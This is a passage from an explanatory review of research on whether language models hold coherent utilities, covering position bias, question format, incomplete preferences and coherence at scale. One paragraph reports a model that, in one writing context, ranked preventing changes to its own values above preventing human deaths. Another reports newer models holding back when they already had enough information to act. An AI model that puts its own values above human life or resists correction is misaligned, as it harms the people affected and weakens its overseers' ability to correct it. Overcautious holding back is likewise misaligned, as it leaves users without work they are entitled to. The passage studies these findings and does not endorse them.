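Mazeika and colleagues checked whether superficial changes to the question affected the utilities. They asked it in seven languages, including Arabic, Korean and Russian, and added typos or changed the capitalization, punctuation and spacing. They also tried different phrasings, such as "Which of these choices would you select?", and different labels, such as "Red" and "Blue" or "1" and "2". In another check, they put the question after long records of software engineering work and repeated it at ten points as each record grew.

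For each kind of change, the researchers calculated the correlation between the utilities from different versions. The correlations were all high and far above those for randomly generated utilities. However, the researchers ran these checks only on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, two related models from the same company, so the results don't show that the other 21 models are equally stable.

A high correlation across many outcomes can also hide changes in utility that affect the exchange rates. Suppose a new wording raises the utility of every outcome about American lives by 0.3 and leaves the others unchanged. If those outcomes are a small part of the list, the overall correlation will barely change. But in the example above, the gap between the countries would fall from 0.9 to 0.6, and one Japanese life would be worth 4.5 American lives instead of 9.5.

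The engineering records had nothing to do with the choices, but *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) tested choices made as part of a task. Five models chose between pairs of 50 outcomes, either with no context or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script. The models could reason briefly before answering. The researchers asked about every pair ten times in each order and fitted a separate utility function for each context.

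The broad ranking hardly changed, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 between contexts. The model ranked nuclear war low and saving lives high whatever it was writing. But on average 61% of outcomes differed significantly in rank between at least two contexts. Within the human-life category, which covered deaths averted and years of life added in seven world regions, the correlation between the two least similar contexts averaged only 0.71.

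Some of these changes affect what people might conclude about safety. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, for six of the seven regions it ranked preventing a change to an AI's own values above preventing one death there. It did so for two regions when writing for a video blog, and for none in the other three contexts. Someone who tested the model only with school essays could conclude that it put its own values ahead of human life, which is the opposite of what they would conclude from the standard question.

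Trhlik and colleagues also compared exchange rates, but they defined them differently, setting the utility of "no change" to zero and dividing one outcome's utility by another's. For a typical pair, the highest ratio across the five contexts was 2.47 times the lowest. Part of that spread is noise, since five noisy estimates would differ even if the context stayed the same. The ratio is also unstable when the second outcome's utility is close to zero, which probably explains why a tenth of pairs varied by a factor of about 22 or more. These are ratios of utilities, not of lives, so they cannot be compared directly with GPT-4o's ten-to-one rates.

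### From a good fit to values

Mazeika and colleagues conclude that "value systems have already emerged in AIs" and that developers should inspect and control them. Their critics dispute what the utility function represents, though few dispute that it predicts most of a model's answers to these questions.

Suppose we showed a language model pairs of cities and asked which had more people. A capable model would answer consistently and rarely produce a cycle, and a Thurstone model would fit its answers very well. The fitted scores would reflect what the model had learned about cities, not a desire for cities to be large. In the same way, a model that had learned which events people generally consider good or bad could answer questions about preferences consistently without caring about the outcomes.

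The similarity between models' utilities fits this explanation. Mazeika and colleagues suspect the similarity comes from training on overlapping text. They also had Llama 3.3 70B answer as each of more than 30 political figures and groups, and fitted utilities to the answers. The utilities it produced when answering as Bernie Sanders had a correlation of 0.98 with those it produced as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, but only 0.13 with those it produced as Donald Trump. Llama can evidently give answers that follow quite different rankings, so a ranking fitted to its answers is not necessarily its own.

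Besides the fit, Mazeika and colleagues cite the results on gambles, means and ends, and open-ended questions, and they could also predict utilities from the models' internal activity. This evidence makes it less likely that the utilities are just a convenient summary of unrelated answers. But a model that had learned accurately what people value would probably pass these tests too. It would have learned that a coin toss for $100 is worth less than $100, and that hard work is good partly because it leads to promotion. It would also need some internal representation of how good each outcome is, just as it needs one of how large each city is.

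Zhou and Ackerman accept that one scale predicts which outcome a model says is better, as their own results support, but argue that this does not establish that the model uses the scale to decide what to do. A ranking shows how a model evaluates outcomes when someone asks it to. Researchers would have to observe the model's behaviour to find out whether it will work harder for an outcome near the top of its ranking, because A-or-B answers cannot show this.

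## How much do option order, labels and question format change the answers?

A model's answer to a forced-choice question can depend on which option comes first, which letter labels it and how the question is phrased, even when the outcomes are the same. Mazeika and colleagues averaged their results over both orders for this reason, but critics doubt that the averages measure preferences.

### How often does swapping the options change the answer?

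In *The Assistant's Ideal Self*, Yazan (2026) asked four recent models which of two qualities, such as honesty and pride, a future update should improve. Each pair from the 32 qualities appeared in both orders, and the models did not reason before answering.

| Model | Winner changed when the options swapped places | Position bias (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 18.8% | 0.07 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 19.8% | 0.11 |
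| Qwen3.8 27B | 43.8% | 0.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 46.2% | 0.45 |

Someone who answered by flipping a coin would change her answer on half of all pairs, so we can't tell position bias from randomness using the middle column alone. In the last column she would score close to 0, because she would favour neither position, while a model that always chose the same position would score 1. Most of Claude Sonnet 5's changes therefore probably came from a preference for one position.

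The size of the effect varies widely. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reports 27 runs in which models chose between texts. Order decided between 8% and 84% of the items, depending on the run, with a median of 40%. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) reports that swapping two statements changed fewer than 9% of the answers from a decision model called JEV, compared with 1.4% when an identical question was repeated. But *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (2026) cites a test in which swapping "yes" and "no" changed about half of JEV's answers.

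The direction of the bias varies too. In Mazeika and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o tended to answer "A" when it had no clear preference, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B". JEV favoured the second option in one study and showed little bias either way in another. People also have position biases. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) found a stronger bias among people than among AI agents in an experiment with randomly ordered titles.

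Option A usually comes first, so a model that favours the letter A looks the same as one that favours the first position. Experimenters can separate the two biases by changing the labels without changing the order. *GYROval* (2026) cites research in which the letter mattered more than the position. It also cites a study in which a bias towards "A" persisted across 43 models when researchers randomized the order.

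*Bits or permutations?* (2026) splits the bias into how often the answer changes with the order and how strongly those changes favour particular letters. Across 41 language model versions, answers changed more often when a model was less accurate and less certain. Which letter benefited depended on which letters the model generally favoured.

### Does always picking A mean indifference?

Critics of *Utility Engineering* pointed to comparisons in which the order of the options influenced the answer more than their content did. Mazeika and colleagues replied in an appendix to the paper that a model does this when it is indifferent and can't declare a tie. A person with no preference might also pick the first option every time. If a model always picks the first option, averaging over both orders gives each option 50%, which is the right figure for an indifferent chooser.

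In their example, GPT-4o chose between a car and a sum of money. With the options in either order, it chose the car when the sum was $1,000 and the money when the sum was $10,000. When the sum was $3,000, it answered "A" in both orders, so it picked a different option each time. Its choice therefore stayed the same in both orders when the difference in value was large enough.

However, a constant bias towards A would produce the same pattern. Suppose a model prefers one option by 1 logit, and whichever option comes first gets a bonus of 3 logits. When the preferred option comes first, its advantage is 1 + 3 = 4, and the model chooses it 98% of the time. When it comes second, its advantage is 1 − 3 = −2, and the model chooses it 12% of the time. Averaged over both orders, the model chooses it 55% of the time, compared with 73% without the bias.

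If position bias added 3 logits to option A, GPT-4o would usually answer "A" in both orders whenever it preferred either the car or the $3,000 by less than 3 logits. It could therefore always answer "A" and still have a preference, as long as that preference was weaker than its position bias.

Mazeika and colleagues also found that utilities fitted to averages over both orders predicted new answers better than utilities fitted without averaging. They call this strong evidence for the indifference explanation, but averaging would also improve the fit if order were a bias, because it would remove most of the distortion. Buchanan and Foster found that position mattered most when two portfolios were about equally good. Either explanation could account for this too, since a constant bias changes the choice only when the options are close.

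Won, Jang and Kim (2026), in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, provide some evidence against the indifference explanation. They gave nine models 18 dilemmas, mostly in Korean, with 40 answers to each and the labels swapped for half of them. On one dilemma, Claude Opus 4.8 answered "B" all 20 times in each order, so the average was exactly 50%. The researchers then counted the dilemmas on which a model's majority letter was the same in both orders:

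| How the researchers reached the model | Claude Opus 4.8 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Usual software client | 11 of 18 | 18 of 18 |
| Directly, without reasoning | 7 of 18 | – |
| Directly, with reasoning enabled | 4 of 18 | 4 of 18 |

An indifferent model that answered at random would have the same majority letter on about six of the 18 dilemmas, so only the figures in the top row are clearly above chance. If a fixed letter meant indifference, both models would have to be indifferent to many dilemmas when run through one piece of software and have preferences about them when run through another. This is possible, because reasoning might create a preference, and the researchers do not claim that answers given with reasoning are the true ones. But it means an average of 50% through the usual client was not a stable fact about the model.

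Reasoning may not explain much of the change. With reasoning enabled, Opus 4.8 reasoned on only 17.6% of the questions, and its choices had already become much more decisive when the researchers stopped using the client. Reasoning also doesn't always reduce position bias. *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* describes a model whose bias changed direction when the researchers turned reasoning off, and Buchanan and Foster found larger position effects when models reasoned.

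### What averaging does to a preference

Averaging preserves the direction of a preference if the bias is equally strong in both orders. The model chooses its preferred option from first position more often than it chooses the other option from first position, so the preferred option's average is always above 50%. The strength is another matter:

| Preference (logits) | Position bias (logits) | Chosen when first | Chosen when second | Average | Without bias |
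|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 88% | 50% | 69% | 73% |
| 1 | 3 | 98% | 12% | 55% | 73% |
| 2 | 3 | 99% | 27% | 63% | 88% |
| 4 | 3 | 99.9% | 73% | 87% | 98% |

Weak preferences shrink the most in proportion to their size. With a bias of 3, a Bradley-Terry model fitted to the averages would turn a preference of 1 into 0.2 and a preference of 4 into 1.9. Rankings are therefore safer than anything that depends on the gaps between utilities, such as exchange rates. A language model will also look more decisive if its position bias falls, even if its preferences stay the same.

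The alternative is to estimate the position bias along with the preference, as Buchanan and Foster did with logit gaps. Choice rates of 98% and 12% correspond to gaps of 4 and −2, which average to the true preference of 1. *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* reports that one model, without reasoning, picked the stereotypical sentence from a pair 35.3% of the time when it came first and 93.9% when it came second. The plain average is 64.6%, but averaging the logits gives about 74%. The 74% figure is only a rough correction, because the original percentages are averages over many pairs of sentences.

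A position term can be hard to fit from sampled answers. A model with a 98% chance of choosing an option will choose it ten times out of ten about 82% of the time, and the logit gap for a rate of 100% is infinite. Researchers who can't read the logits directly have to pool many pairs and assume that the bias is similar across them. If the bias varies from question to question, as it did for JEV, a single position term will correct some pairs too much and others too little.

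Analysing each order separately doesn't remove position bias either. Chawla and colleagues used both orders, four wordings and random labels, and still found violations of strong stochastic transitivity within a single wording and order. They concluded that order effects could not explain the violations. But a constant position bias can produce such violations even when a model has a single ranking. Suppose its scores for A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0, it adds 1 to whichever option comes first in a pair, and the fixed order is C, A, B. It will choose A over B 88% of the time and B over C 50% of the time, but A over C only 73% of the time. Strong stochastic transitivity requires this last figure to be at least 88%, the higher of the other two rates.

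Averaging over both orders solves this problem if the bias is constant, so the violations that Chawla and colleagues found in their combined data are better evidence. But a bias that is larger for some pairs than for others could still have caused those violations.

### Asking for a price instead of a choice

People often choose one bet but put a higher price on another, and language models can also give conflicting answers when the type of question changes. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested this in six models with flights, apartments and hotel rooms. They gave each model a short description of a user's priorities, such as "Keeping the fare low is my main priority", and asked for the most the user would pay for an item. They also described two items with listed prices and asked how much the second price would have to change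 to make the user indifferent between the two.

Suppose a model estimates that the user would pay up to $350 for one flight and $500 for another, and the flights cost $300 and $400. The first flight is worth $50 more than it costs and the second $100 more, so the second could cost another $50 before the user became indifferent between the two. If the model gives $10 when asked directly for this increase, no single set of dollar values fits all its answers. If it gives −$20, the two methods recommend different flights.

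The researchers asked each of 300 questions 15 times and compared the average answers, so that random variation would not count as inconsistency. They also compared a direct answer about two offers with the sum of two answers that linked those offers through a third. The second test used only one type of question.

| Model | Item values and offer comparisons disagree | They favour different offers | Direct and two-step comparisons disagree |
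|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.4% | 12.5% | 68.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.1% | 8.3% | 53.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 83.3% | 2.1% | 38.5% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 64.6% | 4.2% | 39.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 87.5% | 10.4% | 55.2% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 41.7% | 2.1% | 6.2% |

About 5% of comparisons would appear to disagree by chance. The researchers also fitted the best possible set of dollar values to each of nine product and user combinations. Five models failed this test on all nine, and Qwen failed on four.

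Many of the disagreements were small. The typical error of the best-fitting values was between 1.6% and 6.1% of the listed prices for flights and apartments, but between 18.9% and 44.9% for hotel rooms, which the researchers described only by their star ratings. Qwen had the largest error for hotels but failed the fewest tests, probably because its answers varied more, which makes a disagreement harder to detect.

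These models estimated a user's preferences rather than expressing their own, and the researchers did not ask people the same questions. Both tests assume that a dollar is worth the same to the user whatever she has already spent. If it isn't, coherent preferences could produce either kind of disagreement. The assumption is reasonable for small price differences, but the hotel prices ranged from $100 to $1,000 a night. Each pair of offers appeared in only one order, so position bias may have contributed. If every answer were $5 too favourable to the second offer, two steps would add $10 of error and a direct comparison only $5.

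### Small edits to surveys

Researchers often measure a model's values with questionnaires written for people. *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (2026) tested how consistently four models answered six sets of questions, including the World Values Survey, when the wording or format changed. The average consistency score was 0.407 when the order of the options changed, 0.799 when the labels changed, 0.913 when the question was paraphrased and 0.927 when it contained spelling errors. When the order changed, answers were less consistent on questions about values and beliefs (0.328) than on questions with correct answers (0.485).

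Paraphrasing can still change the answers to individual questions. *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance* (2026) cites work by Haller and colleagues, who found that some paraphrases of statements from the Political Compass Test, an online political quiz, reversed a model's position. It also cites Rupprecht and colleagues, who found that larger models were generally more stable on the World Values Survey, but that every model was sensitive to paraphrasing and to the order of the answer options.

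Answer order had little effect on the average results in *AuAu* (2026), a benchmark for authoritarian attitudes. Reversing an agree-disagree scale changed the average result by 0.03, and the models' results in the two orders correlated at 0.93. Changes in different questions or models can cancel out in these averages, but the results suggest that order affects a benchmark's overall score less than it affects any single answer.

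*Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies* (2025) acknowledges that people's survey answers also depend on wording and order. A change in wording shows inconsistency only if the meaning stays the same. When Yazan asked about an update to "you", Gemma 4 chose satisfaction with what it is in 8.1% of comparisons, compared with 41.9% when the update was to "an AI assistant". These answers may not be inconsistent, because a model can coherently have different preferences for itself and for others.

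### Which controls does a sound study need?

A forced-choice study needs to present the options in both orders and report the results for each order as well as the average. Won and colleagues recommend also reporting how often a model still mostly picks the same letter after the options swap places, and comparing this with the rate expected by chance. Without that figure, an average near 50% can't be interpreted. The study also needs to repeat identical questions to show how much of the change after a swap is noise. Random labels help separate a bias towards a letter from a bias towards a position.

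Researchers should test several wordings with the same meaning and recalculate their main result for each one. A high correlation between the utilities from two wordings is not enough to show that an exchange rate stays the same. A second type of question, such as a price or a rating, can reveal inconsistencies that A-or-B questions alone would miss. Offering an option to abstain can help distinguish indifference from a habit of picking one letter.

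A model's answers can also change with the software used to question it. When Won and colleagues questioned Claude Opus 4.8 directly instead of through the usual client, its probability of choosing a given side changed by an average of 31 percentage points, and it switched sides on four of the 18 dilemmas. Studies therefore need to report more than the model's name. They should include the version, the software, any system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the question) and whether the model reasoned, since enabling reasoning does not guarantee that it will.

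## What happens when the chooser may decline to rank the options?

Someone who cannot choose between two jobs may find them equally good, or she may have no ranking of them. We can tell these cases apart with the small-improvement test, which makes one option slightly better. Suppose she is torn between teaching and nursing, and we add $100 a year to the teaching salary. If she found the original jobs equally good, she should now prefer teaching to nursing, by transitivity, because teaching with the extra $100 is better than teaching without it. If she is still just as torn, she has no ranking of the original jobs, and her preferences are incomplete.

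Economists often model a person who declines to rank some options as having several utility functions. *Revealed Incomplete Preferences* (Nielsen and Rigotti, 2022) traces this idea to Robert Aumann's work in 1962. The person prefers one option to another only if every function scores it higher. Say she scores teaching 7 and nursing 5 when she thinks about her evenings, but teaching 4 and nursing 6 when she thinks about being useful. The two functions would still disagree if a raise added 0.1 to both of teaching's scores.

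The test works only if the improvement is large enough to notice. A grain of sugar in coffee would be too small. Similar options are also easier to compare. Someone may see at once that teaching with a raise beats teaching without one, but struggle to compare either with nursing, even though she has a ranking she could work out. A failed test therefore shows that she can't rank the options now, but she might be able to after more thought.

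A forced choice can't reveal any of this, because she has to name a job and the experimenter records a preference. Repeating the question doesn't help much. If she picks teaching half the time both before and after the raise, she may have no ranking, or one so noisy that the raise moves her only from 50% to 51%. Danan (2005) points out in *Dissertation Abstract* that choices reveal preferences straightforwardly if we assume that the preferences are complete. We can't then use the same choices to check that assumption.

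### Paying to wait and leaving it to chance

In *Are preferences complete?*, Danan and Ziegelmeyer (2006) let people postpone a choice between a gamble and a sure amount to a later session, at a small cost. An indifferent person has no reason to pay for a delay, but participants did pay, and the researchers concluded that preferences are "significantly incomplete". However, people with complete preferences also pay for flexibility, for instance when they buy a refundable ticket because their plans may change.

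Cettolin and Riedl (2015) made that objection in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty* and tried a different design. Their participants at Maastricht University chose 21 times between two urns, each with 100 red and black balls, and won €15 if a ball of their chosen colour came out. Participants knew the first urn's mix, which changed by five balls from one choice to the next, but not the second urn's, which stayed the same. They could also tick "I am indifferent between the two urns", in which case a fair random device chose for them.

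This works as a small-improvement test because each row changes the chance of winning from the known urn by five percentage points. Anyone with a complete ranking can be indifferent in at most one row. But suppose someone thinks her chance with the unknown urn could be anywhere from 33% to 47%. She can't rank it against known chances of 35%, 40% or 45%, so she may leave all three choices to the device.

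The researchers also ran a version with a sure €7.50 in place of the unknown urn, and one in which the unknown urn paid €20:

| Alternative to the known urn | People analysed | Left two or more choices to chance |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown urn, €15 prize | 35 | 48% |
| Sure €7.50 | 40 | 10% |
| Unknown urn, €20 prize | 38 | About 60% |

If people had ticked the middle option carelessly, they should have done so just as often with the sure payment. The larger prize also moved the undecided rows towards higher known chances, as incomplete preferences predict. These figures exclude everyone who made an obviously bad choice in the first or last row (20 of the 55 people in the original version), but the results for the full group were similar.

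Cettolin and Riedl (2019) drew a narrower conclusion in the published paper, *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*. About half of the participants made choices that conflict with the combination of complete preferences and a further axiom, certainty independence. The axiom implies that tossing a coin to choose between a known and an unknown urn is never better than both urns. Someone with complete preferences could violate it by preferring the coin toss because it halves her exposure to the unknown urn.

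There is good evidence that some people like to randomize. *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization* (Agranov and Ortoleva, 2015) asked people to choose between the same two lotteries three times in a row and told them the question would be repeated. Even so, 71% changed their answer to at least one question, and 79% of those people said they did so deliberately, typically to hedge. For some questions, participants could pay a small fee to have a coin decide, and 29% did so at least once. Nearly all of this happened on questions where neither lottery was clearly better.

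Paying for a coin toss rules out indifference, but it doesn't establish incompleteness. Suppose someone judges lotteries by two standards and goes by whichever gives the lower value. One lottery is worth $10 by the first standard and $4 by the second, and the other is worth $4 by the first and $10 by the second. She values each at $4, but a coin toss between them might be worth $6 by both standards, so she will pay 50 cents for the toss. Her preferences are complete because she assigns a single value to every lottery and every coin toss.

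A later experiment in *Ranges of Randomization* (Agranov and Ortoleva, 2023) let people randomize in every row of a list in which one option stayed fixed and the other varied. Most people randomized in most rows, so even fairly large improvements in the varying option often didn't settle the choice. Adeney's *Motivating Mixtures* reports an experiment designed to separate the possible reasons for such mixing. Randomness in people's choices explained most of it, and incomplete preferences explained only a small part.

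### Letting people skip the question

Without using coins or fees, Nielsen and Rigotti asked more than 1,300 people online to compare gambles on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb. One gamble, for example, paid $2 for a verb and $14 for anything else. Participants could prefer either gamble, call them equal, or say that they didn't know. The researchers estimated each person's preferences from her answers, used the estimate to predict her choice in a question she never saw, and paid her according to that predicted choice. Participants who didn't know what they preferred therefore had a reason to say so, because a guess could distort the estimate.

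In the main sample, 39% of people said at least once that they couldn't rank two gambles, but they did so in only about 3% of all comparisons. These were also their slowest answers, which makes it unlikely that they were skipping questions to save effort. With more complex and ambiguous gambles, the share of people who said at least once that they couldn't rank a pair rose to 76%.

The same people also answered the questions without the option to skip, a comparison that Nielsen and Rigotti connect with work by Costa-Gomes and co-authors. People violated transitivity far more often when they had to choose. About a third of the violations could be explained by gambles that people had called equal or unranked when allowed to. Some of the cycles in ordinary forced-choice experiments may therefore come from gaps in people's preferences.

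The researchers also report that 95% of people "indirectly" revealed incompleteness, because they preferred one gamble when they could skip and the other when they couldn't. This is much weaker evidence, because someone who reversed her choice by accident on one comparison in ten would have a 96% chance of at least one reversal in 30 comparisons. Reversals were most common on the questions that other people skipped, but errors could also produce this pattern, since people make more of them on close questions.

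The two experiments suggest different sources for the gaps. In Cettolin and Riedl's, repeated ties almost disappeared when all the chances were known, which suggests that people were unsure how likely the outcomes were. But Nielsen and Rigotti's participants were just as likely to report a gap when they knew the exact chances, so they were probably unsure how much risk they wanted. One possible reason for the difference is that a gamble is easier to compare with a sure €7.50 than with another gamble.

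### "Equal" and "depends"

In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 language models which of two values, such as truthfulness and privacy, mattered more, and ranked 16 values by how often each one won. They then ranked the same values by the models' choices in 3,000 dilemmas. The researchers call these choices revealed preferences, but the dilemmas are hypothetical, so both sets of answers are stated preferences. Here too, the models could decline to choose in some versions, by answering "Equal Preference" or "Depends".

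Many models declined to choose when they were allowed to. When comparing values in the abstract, they did so 48% to 100% of the time, depending on the model. In the dilemmas, two generations of Llama models usually still chose an option, while some small Mistral models almost never did.

The new options also changed how well the two rankings matched:

| Abstract comparisons | Dilemmas | Rank correlation between the two |
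|---|---|---|
| Must choose | Must choose | Varied widely (about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B) |
| May decline | Must choose | Much higher (about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B) |
| May decline | May decline | Near zero or negative for many models |

The researchers left out every neutral answer when they calculated the rankings. The improvement in the second row therefore suggests that models' preferences are more meaningful when they can decline to choose than when they must. The sharp drop in the third row is harder to interpret, because the second ranking depends only on the dilemmas in which a model still chose. A model that declines in 99% of the 3,000 dilemmas leaves about 30 choices to rank 16 values. A ranking based on so little data could differ greatly from the first even if the model's preferences were stable.

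"Depends" doesn't necessarily indicate a gap in the ranking either. Someone with a complete ranking of outcomes could sensibly say that whether truthfulness matters more than privacy depends on the situation, because lying about a surprise party is different from lying about a diagnosis. This explanation is less convincing for the dilemmas, which spell out the situation. But a model might also output "Depends" because its post-training rewarded cautious answers to moral questions.

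### Filling the gaps with a rule

With other questions, models rarely decline to answer, even when they should. Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, gave four models lists of other people's preferences and asked questions that the models could not always answer from the lists. Suppose we know only that someone ranks four items a, b, c, d, from best to worst. She may prefer a and d together to b and c, or the reverse, because the first pair has both the best item and the worst.

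All four models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, almost always chose the bundle with the best item, usually without mentioning that this was an assumption. They did so even when that bundle had only one item and the other had 20. When they could write code to find the answer, they built in the same assumption.

Offering "there is not enough information to decide" as an answer helped the models overall, but it could also cause errors. In one task the models had to work out whether a chain of stated preferences connected two items. The extra option helped Gemini 2.5 Pro recognize when no chain existed, but it led Claude Sonnet 4.5 to say there wasn't enough information when there was.

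Newer models may err more towards holding back. In *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can tell when a missing preference could change the choice. If a group's favourite apartment would be the same whatever the missing preference was, the model doesn't need to ask about it. GPT-6 Astra made the right decision in 93% of 4,320 tasks, and 303 of its 321 errors were on tasks where it already had enough information to act. Most of Claude Sonnet 5's errors were of the same kind. Both models did better when the instructions spelled out what an answer had to contain, so the tendency to hold back depends partly on the instructions.

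Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, asked nine models which of two patients should get a kidney. The patients differed in age, drinking habits and number of dependents. In one version, the models could flip a coin instead of choosing. People used the coin in all kinds of cases, but the models rarely did. Even Claude 3.5 Haiku, which used it most, used it much less than people did. Rewording the option as "Both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information" made little difference for most models.

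One reason may be that some models followed a rule that made hard cases easy to decide. In a related task with eight types of patient, two DeepSeek models always favoured the younger patient, no matter how ill that patient was or how much they drank. Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.0 Flash always favoured the lighter drinker. People usually put age first, as the DeepSeek models did, but some combinations of heavy drinking and poor health could outweigh it.

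Dickerson and colleagues also trained four smaller models on the decisions of 132 people. The models had never chosen the coin before training and often did afterwards, but more than 60% of their flips were in cases where the person had made a choice, and they missed more than 75% of people's flips. The researchers conclude that the models did not learn when indecision is appropriate. But the models saw only the patients, not who was deciding. Suppose that for each pair of patients, 30% of people flip the coin. If a model also flips 30% of the time, independently of the person, 70% of its flips will be in cases where the person made a choice, and it will miss 70% of people's flips, even though its rate of flipping matches the population's exactly.

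### Does decisiveness mean completeness?

Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models choose more decisively and interpreted this as a sign that their preferences were becoming complete. But preferences can be complete without being decisive. Someone who considers a kayak and a horse exactly equally good has complete preferences over the two, but may choose each half the time.

Preferences can also be incomplete even when the answers are decisive. A model that has no ranking of two bundles but always picks the one with the best item will give the same answer every time. Averaging over both orders of the options would remove a habit of picking the first one, but it doesn't remove a rule based on what the options contain. Such rules also never produce a cycle, whether the model compares bundles by their best item or patients by age and then by drinking habits. A model that filled every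 gap this way would look complete and transitive, and a utility function would fit its answers well.

Whether a model that settles every comparison by a rule has complete preferences depends on what preferences are. Samuelson proposed treating them as patterns of choice, and on that view the rule is a complete ranking. If preferences are supposed to be a system of values, a rule that the model uses only because it has to answer is weaker evidence of completeness. *Mind the Gap* suggests that models often use rules for this reason, since many that choose when they have to will decline when they can.

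A small-improvement test would provide better evidence than decisiveness. GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders when it chose between a car and $3,000, which Mazeika and colleagues took as indifference. Suppose it also answered "A" in both orders when the car was compared with $4,000 and with $5,000, but always chose $4,000 over $3,000 and $5,000 over $4,000, whichever came first. It could not be indifferent between the car and all three sums. A constant position bias couldn't explain the answers either. Each extra $1,000 would have to outweigh the bias, so the values of $3,000 and $5,000 would differ by more than twice the bias, and the car's value could not differ from both by less than the bias. GPT-4o would either have no ranking of the car and the money or find them much harder to compare than two sums of money.

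## Do language models become more coherent with scale, post-training and reasoning?

Mazeika and colleagues found fewer cycles, more decisive answers and better-fitting utility functions in larger models, and concluded that coherent values emerge with scale. But they mostly plotted these results against each model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, rather than its number of parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Better training data or post-training can also raise a model's MMLU score. Since models answer MMLU questions with letters, a model that favours one letter will do badly on MMLU and also contradict itself more in forced choices.

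### Fewer cycles or less noise?

Suppose someone ranks A over B over C and picks the better option in every pair with probability p. She produces a cycle if she gets A–B and B–C right but A–C wrong, or if she gets the first two wrong and the third right. The total probability is

p²(1 − p) + p(1 − p)² = p(1 − p)

| How often she picks the better option | Cycle rate |
|---|---|
| 50% | 25% |
| 60% | 24% |
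| 75% | 19% |
| 90% | 9% |
| 99% | 1% |

Her ranking is the same in every row. So the cycle rate may fall with scale simply because larger models answer less noisily, not because they have acquired a ranking that smaller models lack. In the same data, models with higher MMLU scores were more decisive, so we should expect them to have fewer cycles too.

The same thing happens if some pairs are easier to choose between than others. A Bradley-Terry chooser with scores of 2, 1 and 0 produces a cycle 13% of the time. Doubling all three scores cuts this to 2.8%, and tripling them cuts it to 0.4%. Halving a language model's temperature has the same effect as doubling its logits, and it doesn't give the model new values.

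Decisiveness alone does not prevent cycles, though, because a model could answer each question the same way every time without its answers following any ranking. The largest models rarely produced cycles, so they must have at least a rough ranking. The smaller models may also have had a ranking but expressed it noisily, or their cycles may have come from switching between rankings, as Chawla and colleagues propose. In that case, larger models might produce fewer cycles because they switch less.

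Buchanan and Foster removed much of the noise by reading logits directly and correcting for position. Qwen 3 8B then had a transitivity score of 0.957 and Llama 3.1 70B scored 1.000, so the smaller model had little room to improve. But the portfolios in their study differed only in return and risk, and a model could rank those consistently without having a ranking of things as different as asteroid strikes, kayaks and carbon taxes.

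### Evidence that capable models are more consistent

Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, found the same trend in revealed preferences. They tested 20 models, which had to answer whichever of two questions they chose. Models that scored higher on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks, tended to have lower cycle rates (the correlation between the score and the logarithm of the cycle rate was −0.67). Across six other indicators, the correlations ranged from −0.64 for a coding index to −0.82 for a science test that 15 of the models had taken. One of the six was release date, at −0.69, so other changes in newer models could also explain the trend.

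Position bias explains some of this correlation. The order of the options was random, so a model that always picked the first one would in effect choose questions at random and produce cycles on a quarter of triples. When the researchers excluded the six most biased models, which would pick their favoured position at least 76% of the time if the questions were equally attractive, the correlation weakened to −0.60 and the rank correlation, −0.43, was no longer significant. In a separate experiment with occupational tasks, excluding seven biased models left a correlation of only −0.25 (p = 0.42).

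Wang and colleagues consider the full results more representative, because contradictory choices are incoherent whatever causes them. That definition makes sense if we are concerned that someone could exploit the contradictions. But if we want to know whether a model ranks the questions, a habit of picking whichever comes first is little evidence either way.

Reasoning is another confound. The six models with the lowest capability scores all answered without reasoning, and the six with the highest scores could all reason. The six models excluded for position bias on questions also answered without reasoning. More capable models also had stronger preferences, even after correction for position (r = 0.51), so some of the fall in cycles would follow from p(1 − p) alone.

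Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested a kind of consistency that is harder to attribute to noise. They asked nine models 16 questions about each of 500 patients, including how likely the patient was to have kidney disease and whether to test for it. They did the same for players in a deception game and for social science experiments. For each case, they used some of a model's answers to infer its degree of belief as a single number, then used that number to predict the other answers. For the most capable models, the predictions put 80% to 95% of cases in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models.

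Some of the questions described the same decision in different ways. A model might be told to test a patient if the chance of disease is above one in three, or it might be told that missing a case is twice as bad as a false alarm. It might also be offered a bet that gains two points if the patient is ill and loses one otherwise. If the chance of disease is p, the bet's expected gain is 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1, which is positive when p is above one in three. Weaker models often needed a higher probability to take the bet than to test the patient in the other versions. These differences largely disappeared in the strongest models.

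Less noise wouldn't remove a systematic difference like this, so capable models do seem more consistent in this respect. But the prompts stated the rule or the payoffs, so part of the improvement may come from following instructions better. The experiment also measured beliefs, and a model could have coherent beliefs about who is ill without ranking what matters coherently. Even in the weaker models, the chance of choosing an action rose weakly and noisily with the inferred belief. This fits the idea that small models can have an ordering that their answers reflect poorly.

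### Does improving an outcome make models choose it more?

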